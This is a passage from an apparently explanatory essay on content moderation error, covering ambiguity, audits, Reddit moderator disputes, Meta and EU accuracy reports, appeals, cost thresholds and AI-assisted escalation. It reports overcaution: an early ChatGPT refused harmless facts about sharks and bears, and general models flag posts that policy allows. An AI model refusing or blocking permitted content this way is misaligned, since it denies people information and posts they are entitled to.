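The random Bluesky sample gives a rough idea of how much the models could still improve. Gemini 3.5's precision of 0.55 and recall of 0.67 imply 20 to 25 errors per 1,000 posts, while GPT-5.6, with an F1 of 0.41, made more than 40. Although its F1 of 0.60 looks poor, Gemini differed from the final labels less often than the two human annotators initially differed from each other (on 31 posts). But if only the 10 posts that the annotators could not settle by discussion were truly contestable, at least half of Gemini's errors were avoidable.

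Even a policy of several hundred lines can leave some cases in the penumbra that Hart described. Under Berlin and Swanda's constitutions, three leading models disagreed 191 times. The researchers examined a random sample of these cases and judged most genuinely ambiguous. Each model had cited a different but real provision of the constitution. For example, a rule about the presence of slurs could conflict with an exemption for education. A person could settle such cases only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the constitution addressed but did not make clear.

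Berlin and Swanda propose using labels from models as the ground truth, since models apply the constitution more consistently than people do. That would help a platform check whether a cheaper classifier follows its policy. It would also make the best attainable score look higher without changing how many users object to the decisions. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Wang and Song tested four models, each from a different company, and found that all four were wrong about the same item 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors concerned abuse of individuals, which the models called hate speech more often than the test's definition warranted.

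A model could help with contested posts, without resolving them, by estimating the share of reviewers who would object. A platform could then send a post with a soft label of 0.4 to a specialist and automatically remove one at 0.98. Policy-reading models are not yet good at giving such graded estimates. Ovalle and colleagues found that the probabilities behind these models' verdicts cluster near 0 or 1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost equalled Iris in F1 on users' requests, but when each system could flag at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris caught 78.6%. Iris separates harmful requests from safe ones better, but that does not prove that its scores match the share of people who would object.

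### The same sorting task in chatbot training

Willner argues that the people who train chatbots face the same problem as moderators. To make a model behave well, developers collect prompts and responses, sort the responses into better and worse ones, and adjust the model to produce more of the better ones. People or another AI system can do the sorting, but either way someone has to decide what counts as a violent or hateful response, and mistakes in that decision become part of the chatbot's behaviour.

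His example is an early version of ChatGPT that would not give facts about sharks. OpenAI had trained it to avoid helping people plan violence or describing violence graphically. The model generalised too far and began avoiding the topic of dangerous animals, including bears. Nobody at OpenAI thought that facts about sharks should be off limits, so the model had failed to sort an easy case correctly. The example shows that training a chatbot involves the same sorting task as content moderation, but it is not evidence that language limits accuracy.

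Developers also classify what goes into and comes out of a finished chatbot. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out material about biology or self-harm, then a policy-reading model to check it against a detailed list of categories. For images and its video generator Sora 2, the policy-reading model checks outputs as the system produces them and blocks unsafe ones. A vague category causes the same problem here as on a social network, because reviewers who can't agree on when a story about self-harm becomes encouragement can't give the filter a consistent standard.

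A platform that moderates with a general model also inherits the sorting of content that went into the model's training. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) says that even leading models tend to classify posts according to their own safety training, and that no system entirely solves the problem of interpretation. Willner's company sells a rival model, but Llama Guard's poor results under Bluesky's policy fit his description. A model that has learned to treat any mention of violence as dangerous may flag a survivor's account of a shark attack, even if the platform's policy plainly allows it.

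## Telling unavoidable error from poor execution and lack of will

A platform that has estimated the lowest error rate it could reach still has to explain any errors beyond that rate. Some will be failures of execution, which better tools, training, staffing or context would have prevented. Others will be failures of will, which the platform knew about and could have fixed but didn't.

Willner thinks people blame a lack of will too soon. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner compared arguments about technology companies to the problem of evil, the theological puzzle of how a good and all-powerful God could allow suffering. The equivalent puzzle is why bad things happen to people on Facebook if Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is good and fully controls it. People usually answer that the company is indifferent, greedy or malicious. Willner didn't rule these out, but he thought the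 root of the problem was that platforms are "very far from omnipotent" and moderate badly because they are bad at sorting posts.

It makes sense to check first whether a company could have succeeded, because if it could not, its failure is weak evidence about its motives. But a company's own choices can make it incapable. Willner says that moderation is poorly paid and that people with better options leave, which helps to explain why Airbnb's outsourced safety staff stayed for only nine months. A company that loses its reviewers before they have learned the rules is bad at moderation, but higher pay might fix this.

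### Auditing the errors

An audit can separate these causes in four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of posts, including ones the platform left up. Have a competent reviewer label each post without seeing the platform's label, and count the mismatches.
2. Show the mismatched posts to several experts, with the thread, the account's history and whatever else the platform could have used.
3. Subtract the estimated minimum error, calculated for the same posts and the same ground truth.
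4. Ask of each remaining error whether a remedy existed, whether the platform knew about the problem and whether it could afford the remedy.

Even the best system would be wrong on 34 of the 1,000 invented posts, or 3.4%. If the audit finds 120 mismatches, an error rate of 12%, that leaves 86 errors, or 8.6 percentage points, to explain. The table shows one set of bad decisions that would produce this result.

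| What the platform did | Posts | Extra errors per post | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts that 1% of reviewers would remove | 70 | 0.98 | 68.6 |
| Left up posts that 90% of reviewers would remove | 20 | 0.80 | 16.0 |
| Removed posts that 40% of reviewers would remove | 7 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| Total | 97 | | 86.0 |

In the first row, a randomly chosen reviewer would disagree with each removal 99% of the time, but with leaving the post up only 1% of the time. Each removal therefore adds 0.98 errors to the minimum.

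The contested posts explain very little of the gap, because even removing all 50 of them would have added only 10 errors. A platform whose error rate is far above its minimum must be mislabelling clear posts, and it can't blame those errors on ambiguous language.

The experts in the second step should agree with the platform on 28 or 29 of the 120 mismatches, those where the first reviewer made a mistake or held a minority view. They may also find that the minimum error rate was set too high. In the earlier example, showing reviewers the senders' histories cut the minimum from 3.4% to 1.5%. If the platform had those histories but withheld them from its reviewers, and its error rate is still 12% when the experts use them, the platform has to explain the 10.5-point difference.

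The last step requires tracing each bad decision to its cause. Suppose the platform does this for all 97.

| Cause | Posts | Did a remedy exist? | Did the platform know? | Could it afford the remedy? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword filter that staff complained about a year ago | 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failure of will |
| A classifier still applying last year's policy | 25 | Yes | No | Yes | Execution failure |
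| Reviewers with too little time to read long posts | 20 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the cost |
| Close calls on contested posts | 7 | No | | | Close to the minimum |

Outsiders will find it hardest to establish what the platform knew. The evidence is mostly in internal complaints, earlier appeals and warnings from oversight bodies. A platform should not escape blame by never looking for problems, so an auditor should also ask what a routine check would have revealed.

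Whether a remedy is workable depends on its side effects as well as its cost. Switching off the keyword filter might let through violations that nothing else catches, in which case the platform would need a replacement first. Giving reviewers twice as long would roughly double the wage bill, and whether that is too much depends on the harm from the 20 missed violations and the size of the company.

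The 8.6 points are also uncertain. A sample of 1,000 posts puts the observed error rate within about two points of the true one. Estimating the minimum error rate from only a few reviewers per post tends to give too low a figure, which makes the platform look worse than it is.

### Disputes between Reddit's moderators

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, where volunteer moderators enforce their own rules and set up bots to help. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) used public logs to study 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 subreddits over five years. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposing actions on it, and they treated the last action as correct.

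| First and last moderator | Share of disputed sequences |
|---|---|
| Bot, then human | 87.00% |
| Human, then human | 7.79% |
| Bot, then bot | 4.47% |
| Human, then bot | 0.73% |

In 93% of the sequences in which a bot acted first and a human second, the bot removed a comment and the human then approved it. This pattern accounts for about four-fifths of all disputed sequences.

Many of these removals came from crude keyword filters. One subreddit's bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" under a ban on transgender topics because it matched the letters "tren". Another bot treated "europoor" as a racist term when a commenter was joking about his own body fat. The first removal is plainly an execution failure. No competent reader would think "entrenched" refers to transgender people, so the comment's soft label is close to zero, and matching only whole words would have prevented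 the error.

Such a bot only matches a string of letters, so a human who overrules it isn't disagreeing with another reader about what the rule means. Some of the removals may not have been mistakes. Nearly 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review, and at least one subreddit's bot filtered every comment by default. A moderator who approves a comment held this way is finishing a check that the subreddit chose to make.

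Disputes between humans are more likely to reflect real ambiguity, since both people could read the comment and knew the rules. Where a reason was recorded, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Whether a comment is trolling depends on what its writer intended. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, rarely led to disputes.

Some disputes between human moderators probably also result from inadequate training. In 11,587 pairs of opposing human decisions, the moderator who reversed the first decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, which would make many of the original decisions avoidable mistakes. But 51 days is a small gap among moderators who may have served for years, and senior moderators might prevail because they have more authority.

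To compare how hard the cases were, the researchers used a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI. It shows how much reading a comment helps a trained language model to predict the final decision:

PVI = log₂(probability given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

A higher PVI means an easier case. Suppose half of all cases end in removal, so without the text the model puts the chance of removal at 0.5. If it reads a comment that moderators removed and puts the chance at 0.8, the PVI is 0.68. If it puts the chance at 0.2, the PVI is −1.32, because the text made its prediction worse.

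They also gave six language models 24,000 cases, along with each subreddit's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove the content. The table shows the results for Llama 70B, which did best, as macro-F1, the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Type of case | Difficulty of the text, compared with undisputed human decisions | Llama 70B's macro-F1 |
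|---|---|---|
| Humans only, undisputed | | 0.61 |
| Bot involved, disputed | Easier | 0.59 |
| Humans only, disputed | Harder | About 0.51 |
| Bot involved, undisputed | Harder | About 0.51 |

These results support the distinction between keyword mistakes and ambiguity. The text usually made the right answer fairly clear when a person had overruled a bot, but the model did little better than chance when two people had disagreed. The model may have scored poorly on undisputed bot decisions partly because some of them were mistakes that no human caught.

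Alipour and colleagues go further and argue that cases disputed between humans are inherently hard and that more capable models may not be enough, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The models saw a single comment, while moderators could read the conversation around it, so missing context could also explain the low scores. Even on undisputed decisions, the best model reached only 0.61, which suggests that it lacked information or didn't understand the community's habits. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

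The study's headline figure, that about one case in seven is disputed, also needs care. It is based on a calculation that 13.54% of *actions* belonged to disputed cases. If that description is right, disputes affected at most 8% of the 3.7 million comments, because each dispute involves at least two actions. The paper also reports that 54% of disputes involved only humans, which is incompatible with about 91% of disputes starting with a bot. But humans would be expected to take about 54% of the actions in those disputes, so the researchers were probably counting actions in both places.

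Most comments received only one action (the logs record 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments), so nobody had a chance to object, and "undisputed" doesn't mean that moderators agreed. The sample is also unusual, because its subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers picked those with the most data and at least 250 disputes ending each way. They discarded everything after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so the study covers only an older generation of bots. The logs are good evidence that crude automation can cause most of a community's disputes, but they can't be used to estimate how common ambiguity is on Reddit, let alone on Facebook.

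### An hour's work on undressing requests

By January 2026 Willner was accusing some platforms of lacking the will to prevent harm. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been letting people turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Willner built a filter to block such requests, using real examples from X, and says it took about an hour. It catches one-word commands such as "strip", euphemisms, hypothetical questions and requests in several languages, but allows requests for new pictures of fictional characters. He concluded that platforms that fail to prevent this kind of harm have "decided not to".

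This is consistent with Willner's 2024 talk, in which he blamed most bad moderation on incapacity and predicted that language models would reduce it. Once a cheap tool can sort content, incapacity no longer explains poor moderation in the categories the tool handles well. Willner still thinks the tool may be unable to handle highly subjective categories, but people seldom disagree about whether "undress her" is a request to undress someone.

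He has a commercial interest in this argument, because he built the filter with the product of his company, Zentropi. He reports no error rates, and he had tested the filter on only one set of examples and expected it to be less accurate on others. He has made the filter public, so anyone can test it, but an hour's work on one dataset does not prove that it would withstand users determined to get round it.

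Better evidence comes from xAI's response, if Willner describes it correctly. He says the company did "essentially nothing" until it was forced to act, and then blocked the requests only where the law required it. A company that can block a request in one country already has a remedy and would have to explain why it doesn't use it elsewhere. By Willner's account, xAI also knew about the problem by then. His filter runs on a single consumer graphics card, so cost is an unlikely obstacle.

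Ambiguous language does not excuse xAI for letting undressing requests through, but whether this was a moderation error depends on the company's rules. If the rules prohibited these requests, failing to block them showed a lack of will. If the rules allowed them in some countries, the requests were classified correctly there, and the objection is to the rule.

### Meta's shrinking number of mistakes

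Few platforms publish enough for a full audit, so outsiders must rely on the error figures companies choose to release. When Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, it said it had been removing too many posts by mistake. It estimated that one to two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats that figure. The estimate excluded action against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so the estimate implies hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals daily.

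Meta then said that its mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but it didn't explain how it had calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a weekly reduction of more than 75% by the next quarter. But Meta's first published worldwide measure of precision, for the third quarter of 2025, showed that about one in ten removals was still wrong. If the error rate had started at perhaps 15%, a 75% reduction would have brought it below 4%.

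These figures need not conflict, because the reductions covered only the United States and may be in the number of mistakes rather than the rate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the number of mistakes rises when the company removes more content, even if its precision stays the same. Likewise, a platform that cuts its removals from 1,000 to 250, with 15% still wrong, makes 75% fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate.

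Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, and its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The drop in hateful conduct removals presumably came partly from the new rules, which allowed posts that used to be violations. Social Media Today objected that less enforcement is bound to produce fewer mistakes while letting through more harmful content. Meta's own figures partly support this. The company said that violent and graphic content became more prevalent on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025 because of changes it had made to reduce mistakes, and that it had since taken steps to limit the increase.

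A later change looks more like better sorting. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, while overall precision did not fall. Meta attributed the drop to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. If the improvement is real, many of the earlier misses were execution failures, because a new tool prevented similar ones under rules written in the same inexact language. But Meta had also said it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so some of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

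Another of Meta's errors is easier to classify. Meta said that a bug more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for a very brief period late in 2025.

### Accuracy reports under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports in a standard format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the scores that eight platforms gave themselves.

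If one batch of posts produced a platform's three scores, they also determine what share of that batch violated the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)]

The numerator is errors per post, and the denominator is errors per violating post. The last column applies this formula to the published scores.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
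|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
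| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

The platforms evidently scored themselves on very different mixes of posts. Facebook's systems missed nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because almost everything in its batch was permitted. TikTok's accuracy is lower, but its batch seems to have been almost all violations, so the two figures can't show which company moderates better. Snapchat's three scores can't all come from one batch. It reported by country instead of by language, so its overall figures may be averages of separate results.

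Under the usual definition of recall, YouTube's figure for users' content would mean that its systems caught 3 of every 2,000 violations. Trujillo and colleagues say the contrast with its near-perfect recall on advertisements raises questions about how to interpret the figures. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, since a system that missed nearly all violations would be of little use.

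*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the law requires platforms to disclose their method but doesn't define accuracy. A platform could have people relabel a sample of its decisions, or it could report the share of its decisions that were not overturned on appeal. Under the second definition, it could raise its accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

### Why appeals are not a fair sample

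In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). This percentage covers only contested decisions, so it is not the platforms' overall error rate.

People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the others, the platform will receive 300 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. A perfect appeals team would reverse 40% of the decisions it reviewed, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. If spammers appealed every removal, the reversal rate would fall even though the original removals were no more accurate.

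Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show that appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrongful removals, whoever chooses to appeal, because every justified reversal corrects one. In their invented example, a platform that has promised an error rate of no more than 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. At least 4.7% of its removals seem to have been wrong, so it has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

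This method works only if the reversals concern the same million removals and the appeal reviewers used the same evidence and standard as the first reviewers. If a platform restores a post after seeing a new message from the user, the reversal does not show that the first reviewer misjudged the available facts. The method also works in only one direction, because a low number of reversals may mean that few people appealed or that the platform refused to admit its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real platform's records.

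Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The report's results depend heavily on which decisions one counts.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 |
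| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Found for the user by default | 7,378 |

In a default decision, the platform did not supply the content, so nobody judged whether it had broken a rule. The centre overturned 88% of decisions when defaults are counted, but 59% when it could review the content (52% for removed posts and 63% for posts that platforms had left up). Defaults also raised the rate in its first report. RTÉ reported that the centre had sided with users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, but that about two-thirds of those were defaults.

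The overturn rate for reviewed content rose to 74% in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The rise may reflect a change in the mix of disputes rather than worse moderation by platforms. Fraud and scams had become the largest category of eligible disputes by then, and in the earlier figures the centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave reported scams up.

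A reversal rate also cannot separate ambiguity from bad execution. In one of the centre's cases, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. That was an execution failure, and Meta restored the picture after the centre's decision. In other cases, the centre may simply have disagreed with the platform about whether the content fell within a contested category. To tell these apart, the centre would need to have several people judge each case independently and publish how often they disagreed.

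### Does talk of impossibility excuse neglect?

Because some moderation errors are unavoidable, a company may be tempted to claim that all of its errors are. Outsiders can rarely check this claim because the company holds the posts, the context and the internal complaints. Masnick's theorem is especially easy to misuse this way because it never defines moderating "well".

Suspicion of Meta comes from critics of wrongful removals as well as from people who want it to remove more. EFF, which has long criticised wrongful removals, said in January 2025 that Meta's plan to reduce mistakes was positive in theory, but doubted that a company with Meta's record would carry out the careful and sincere reform the problem required.

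Defenders of the impossibility argument reply that demanding perfection is also harmful, because platforms will remove too much. In the example of 1,000 invented posts, a system that removes the 50 likely violations and all 50 contested posts catches 65 of the 74 violations. The other nine are scattered among 900 posts that look harmless, and the system has no information that distinguishes them. If a regulator required the platform to catch 95% of violations, it would have to remove about 530 of those 900 posts to find five more.

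The reply is right about targets above the ceiling, but it does not apply to a platform well below it. In the audit example, the platform could have eliminated most of its 8.6 points of avoidable error by fixing a filter and retraining a classifier. Neither change would have required it to remove more harmless posts, and fixing the filter would have prevented some from being removed.

A regulator could avoid both dangers by setting targets for precision and recall together, a little below the estimated ceiling. A target for recall alone rewards excessive removal, while a target for precision alone rewards removing only the most blatant violations. Agarwal and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to declare any target in advance, so a platform can report a poor score without breaking a promise. They expect platforms forced to declare a target would choose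 an easy one, and suggest requiring platforms to publish the target they use internally.

Some failures can be told apart from unavoidable error without such a calculation. In the year to September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that it needed for its reviews, and received two. Vague wording in Google's policies can't explain this, whatever the reason was.

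## Deciding the cases no rule settles

Even after a platform repairs its filters and tightens its rules, competent reviewers will disagree about some posts. The platform must still decide whether to remove each one or leave it up. A method for deciding these posts may lower the minimum error or change what the label means, but often it only changes who suffers from the mistakes.

### Choosing which error to prefer

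Suppose the platform thinks a post has probability p of violating the policy. If it removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful removal. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × the cost of a missed violation. Removal has the lower expected cost when p is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation)

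Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general threshold for classifiers whose mistakes do unequal harm. If wrongly removing a post as a threat counts as 1 unit of harm and missing a real threat counts as 4, the threshold for removal is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. A platform might reverse these weights for satire, since deleting a political joke does more damage than leaving up a tasteless one, and this would raise the threshold to 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. A post with a 0.4 probability of breaking the rules should come down under the first threshold and stay up under the second.

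The table applies both sets of costs to the 1,000 invented posts, using the share of reviewers who would remove a post as its probability.

| What the platform removes | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Total errors | Cost for threats | Cost for satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 likely violations | 5 | 29 | 34 | 121 | 49 |
| Those and the 50 contested posts | 35 | 9 | 44 | 71 | 149 |

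Because missing a threat is weighted as more harmful than removing a harmless post, the platform should remove the contested posts even though it will make ten more errors. Changing the threshold cannot lower the minimum error. Here it means the platform misses fewer threats but wrongly removes more posts from users whose harmless posts look like threats.

No dataset records how bad each kind of mistake is, so somebody has to decide. Rough figures are often enough. A post with a 0.4 probability of being a threat should come down whenever a missed threat is more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal, so people who put the ratio at three and at ten would make the same decision. The formula helps less when nobody knows whether a post is a threat or a joke about threats. If deleting the joke would be as bad as leaving up the threat, the threshold is 0.5, and the platform is back to following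 the majority. The formula also requires reliable probabilities. Many policy-reading models give nearly every post a probability close to 0 or 1, so thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 would produce almost the same decisions.

In 2025, Meta in effect raised its threshold for removing content, risking more missed violations to reduce mistaken removals. It said that a main reason mistaken removals fell was "requiring more confidence that content violates our policies before we remove it", according to R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*. Meta kept searching for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for milder ones, which makes sense if missing a severe violation does more harm.

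The effect of the higher threshold is hard to isolate because Meta also switched off some faulty automated systems, which should reduce mistakes without any trade-off. Meta did attribute a later rise in violent content to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and a higher threshold produces that kind of trade-off.

### Proportionality and probability

Platforms usually make these choices without announcing them. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argued that they should make them openly, using Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks as an example. Facebook introduced the ban in March 2020 to stop people profiting from the pandemic. A month later, its software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospital staff, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. For Douek, Facebook had to decide both whether the ban was good in principle and how many volunteers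 it was willing to block to stop a given number of scammers.

Douek's argument rests on two principles. Proportionality requires a platform to weigh a speaker's interest against other interests, such as safety and privacy, to give stronger justification for heavier restrictions, and to use the mildest restriction that achieves its purpose. Probability means accepting that any rule will produce errors at a platform's scale, then choosing a tolerable error rate and the direction in which the system should err. In her account, American free speech law has long erred toward tolerating harmful speech to avoid silencing protected speech. She thinks platforms should weigh both the harm of leaving speech up and the harm of removing it.

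When platforms sent their moderators home during the pandemic, they could either let software remove more posts by mistake or let more harmful material through. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube relied more on software and warned users to expect more errors. Douek thinks platforms make milder versions of this choice all the time. She cites Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who said the company's policy teams compared false positive rates when testing different rules.

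Douek's proposal doesn't reduce the minimum error, but it gives outsiders a way to judge the errors that remain. Platforms would have to publish error rates and explain what they weighed, which she says they have done badly so far. Critics of proportionality also complain that weighing every case in context makes decisions less predictable, the usual drawback of a standard.

Ananny (2019) argues in *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* that an average error rate can conceal how mistakes affect particular people. At the time, Facebook offered its interface in 111 languages, but its software could detect hate speech in only 30. A low overall error rate would do little to help speakers of the other languages. A platform that adopts Douek's approach should therefore publish error rates by language and by group, which requires larger samples and more personal data.

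In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek urged lawmakers to look beyond correcting individual errors to the decisions platforms make when they design their systems. Kate Klonick raised a different objection in her reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She agreed that moderation is full of trade-offs and can't be perfect. But she argued that individual decisions are part of the system too, and that treating systemic reform as an alternative to them could undo procedural protections that users had only recently won. She also thought it dangerous to let a government agency enforce a standard as undefined as the "quality" of moderation.

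Klonick is right that users still need appeals, because a tolerable error rate doesn't help someone whose harmless post was removed. Appeals help most when the right decision is clear, since a second reviewer with the same information may disagree with the first about a contested post.

### Actions milder than removal

Under proportionality, a platform also has more choices about what to do with a post. Douek lists warning screens, reduced circulation, fact-check labels, loss of advertising income, limits on sharing, and blocking a post only in certain countries. These measures are most useful when the platform is unsure.

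Suppose a post is either satire or a real threat, and that removing satire and leaving up a threat would each do 4 units of harm. A warning screen would do 1 unit of harm if the post is satire, because it puts off some readers, and 1.5 if it is a threat, because some people click through. The table gives the expected harm of each action.

| Probability that it is a threat | Leave up | Warning screen | Remove |
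|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.45 | 0.4 |

The screen is the best choice when the probability is between about 0.29 and 0.67. Reviewers disagree about the post as much as before, so the minimum error on the original yes-or-no question is unchanged. By adding a third answer, the platform has changed the task and reduced the damage a mistake does.

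The third answer creates a second boundary, between posts to screen and posts to remove, and reviewers will disagree about that one too. A screen also protects readers better than it protects the target. If a stalker writes that he knows which bus Helen's daughter takes, hiding the words behind a warning does little to protect Helen.

Companies have reported large effects from milder actions. WhatsApp said that limits on forwarding cut the spread of viral messages by 70%, and YouTube said that it had reduced the time people spent watching recommended "borderline" videos by the same percentage. Neither figure measures how much harm was prevented. WhatsApp's limits slowed popular jokes and useful advice along with false rumours. People may also never notice that a platform has reduced the circulation of their posts, in which case they can't appeal.

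### Sending doubtful posts to people

A platform with too few reviewers to read every post has to guess which ones need review. *Knowing When to Escalate*, a November 2026 conference paper, tests whether disagreement between AI agents can predict disagreement between people.

The researchers gave GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, five sets of instructions, each stressing a different concern: protection from harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of the five resulting agents read a post, wrote a justification and chose whether to keep or remove the post. Software then measured how similar the justifications were. The researchers sorted posts into four groups by whether at least four agents agreed on the verdict and whether their justifications were similar.

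They set the similarity cut-off using 200 posts and tested the method on 1,000 others from a hate speech collection that keeps each annotator's rating. The task was to find the quarter of posts on which the human ratings varied most. The table compares the method with six alternatives.

| Signal | Correlation with human disagreement | ROC AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of verdicts and justifications | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
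| Classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Difference between the five justifications | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Variety of meanings in ten answers from one model | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Split between the five verdicts | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Consistency of one agent over ten runs | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

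Sending every post to a person would have given an F1 of about 0.40, so the method is useful but far from reliable. Two other models gave similar results. The agents needed instructions that gave them different points of view. When all five had the same instructions, F1 fell to 0.50 and the method no longer did better than simply comparing justifications.

The researchers expected people to disagree most about posts where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, and they did. Human disagreement on those 127 posts averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it was nearly as high, at 0.73, on the 635 posts where both the reasons and the verdicts differed. More worryingly, the researchers suggest automating decisions on posts where the agents agreed on both, yet human disagreement on the 41 such posts averaged 0.59, well above the 0.34 for posts where the agents reached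 the same verdict for different reasons. With only 41 posts, this could be due to chance, but a platform should check before it lets software decide them.

In one post, the writer complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were ruining what "we" had built. The agents concerned with harm and community norms recommended removing it, while those concerned with free expression and the law recommended keeping it. Human annotators were also sharply divided, with a disagreement score of 0.82. The post doesn't identify "these people", who could be an ethnic minority or the new management of a football club.

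If a human reviewer can settle the question by opening the thread, escalation lowers the minimum error, because the decision uses information that the model lacked. If the thread doesn't settle it, the reviewer adds only one more opinion. Suppose 40% of reviewers would remove a post. The majority's answer, to keep the post up, would contradict a randomly chosen reviewer 40% of the time, but a single reviewer's judgment would do so 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so paying for the extra review would make the labels less predictable.

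A reviewer can still be worth the money if she has the authority to interpret the rule, record her reasons and ask the policy team to clarify the rule. She can't do this if the platform gives her only 30 seconds and two buttons. The agents also add expense, since each post needs five model responses before a person sees it.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

A majority vote gives the most influence to whichever group supplied most of the annotators. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing deliberately whose judgment counts. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The platform then specifies a jury, for instance six women and six men, divided equally among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It can also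 find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. The new juries' verdicts differed from the standard method's on 14% of comments.

That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the 14% of verdicts improved, because jury learning predicts what a chosen group would say and the other method predicts what annotators in general would say. Jury learning can raise the maximum possible accuracy if the chosen people agree with one another more than the general pool does. Otherwise it reduces errors for people on the jury and increases them for people outside it. The system also predicts jurors' votes instead of collecting them. On a five-point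 scale, its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) worried that the person choosing the jury would bring their own biases, so their system chooses automatically. One model predicts which group a comment might harm, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it. The argument for giving these people priority is that they would suffer the harm and probably know most about it.

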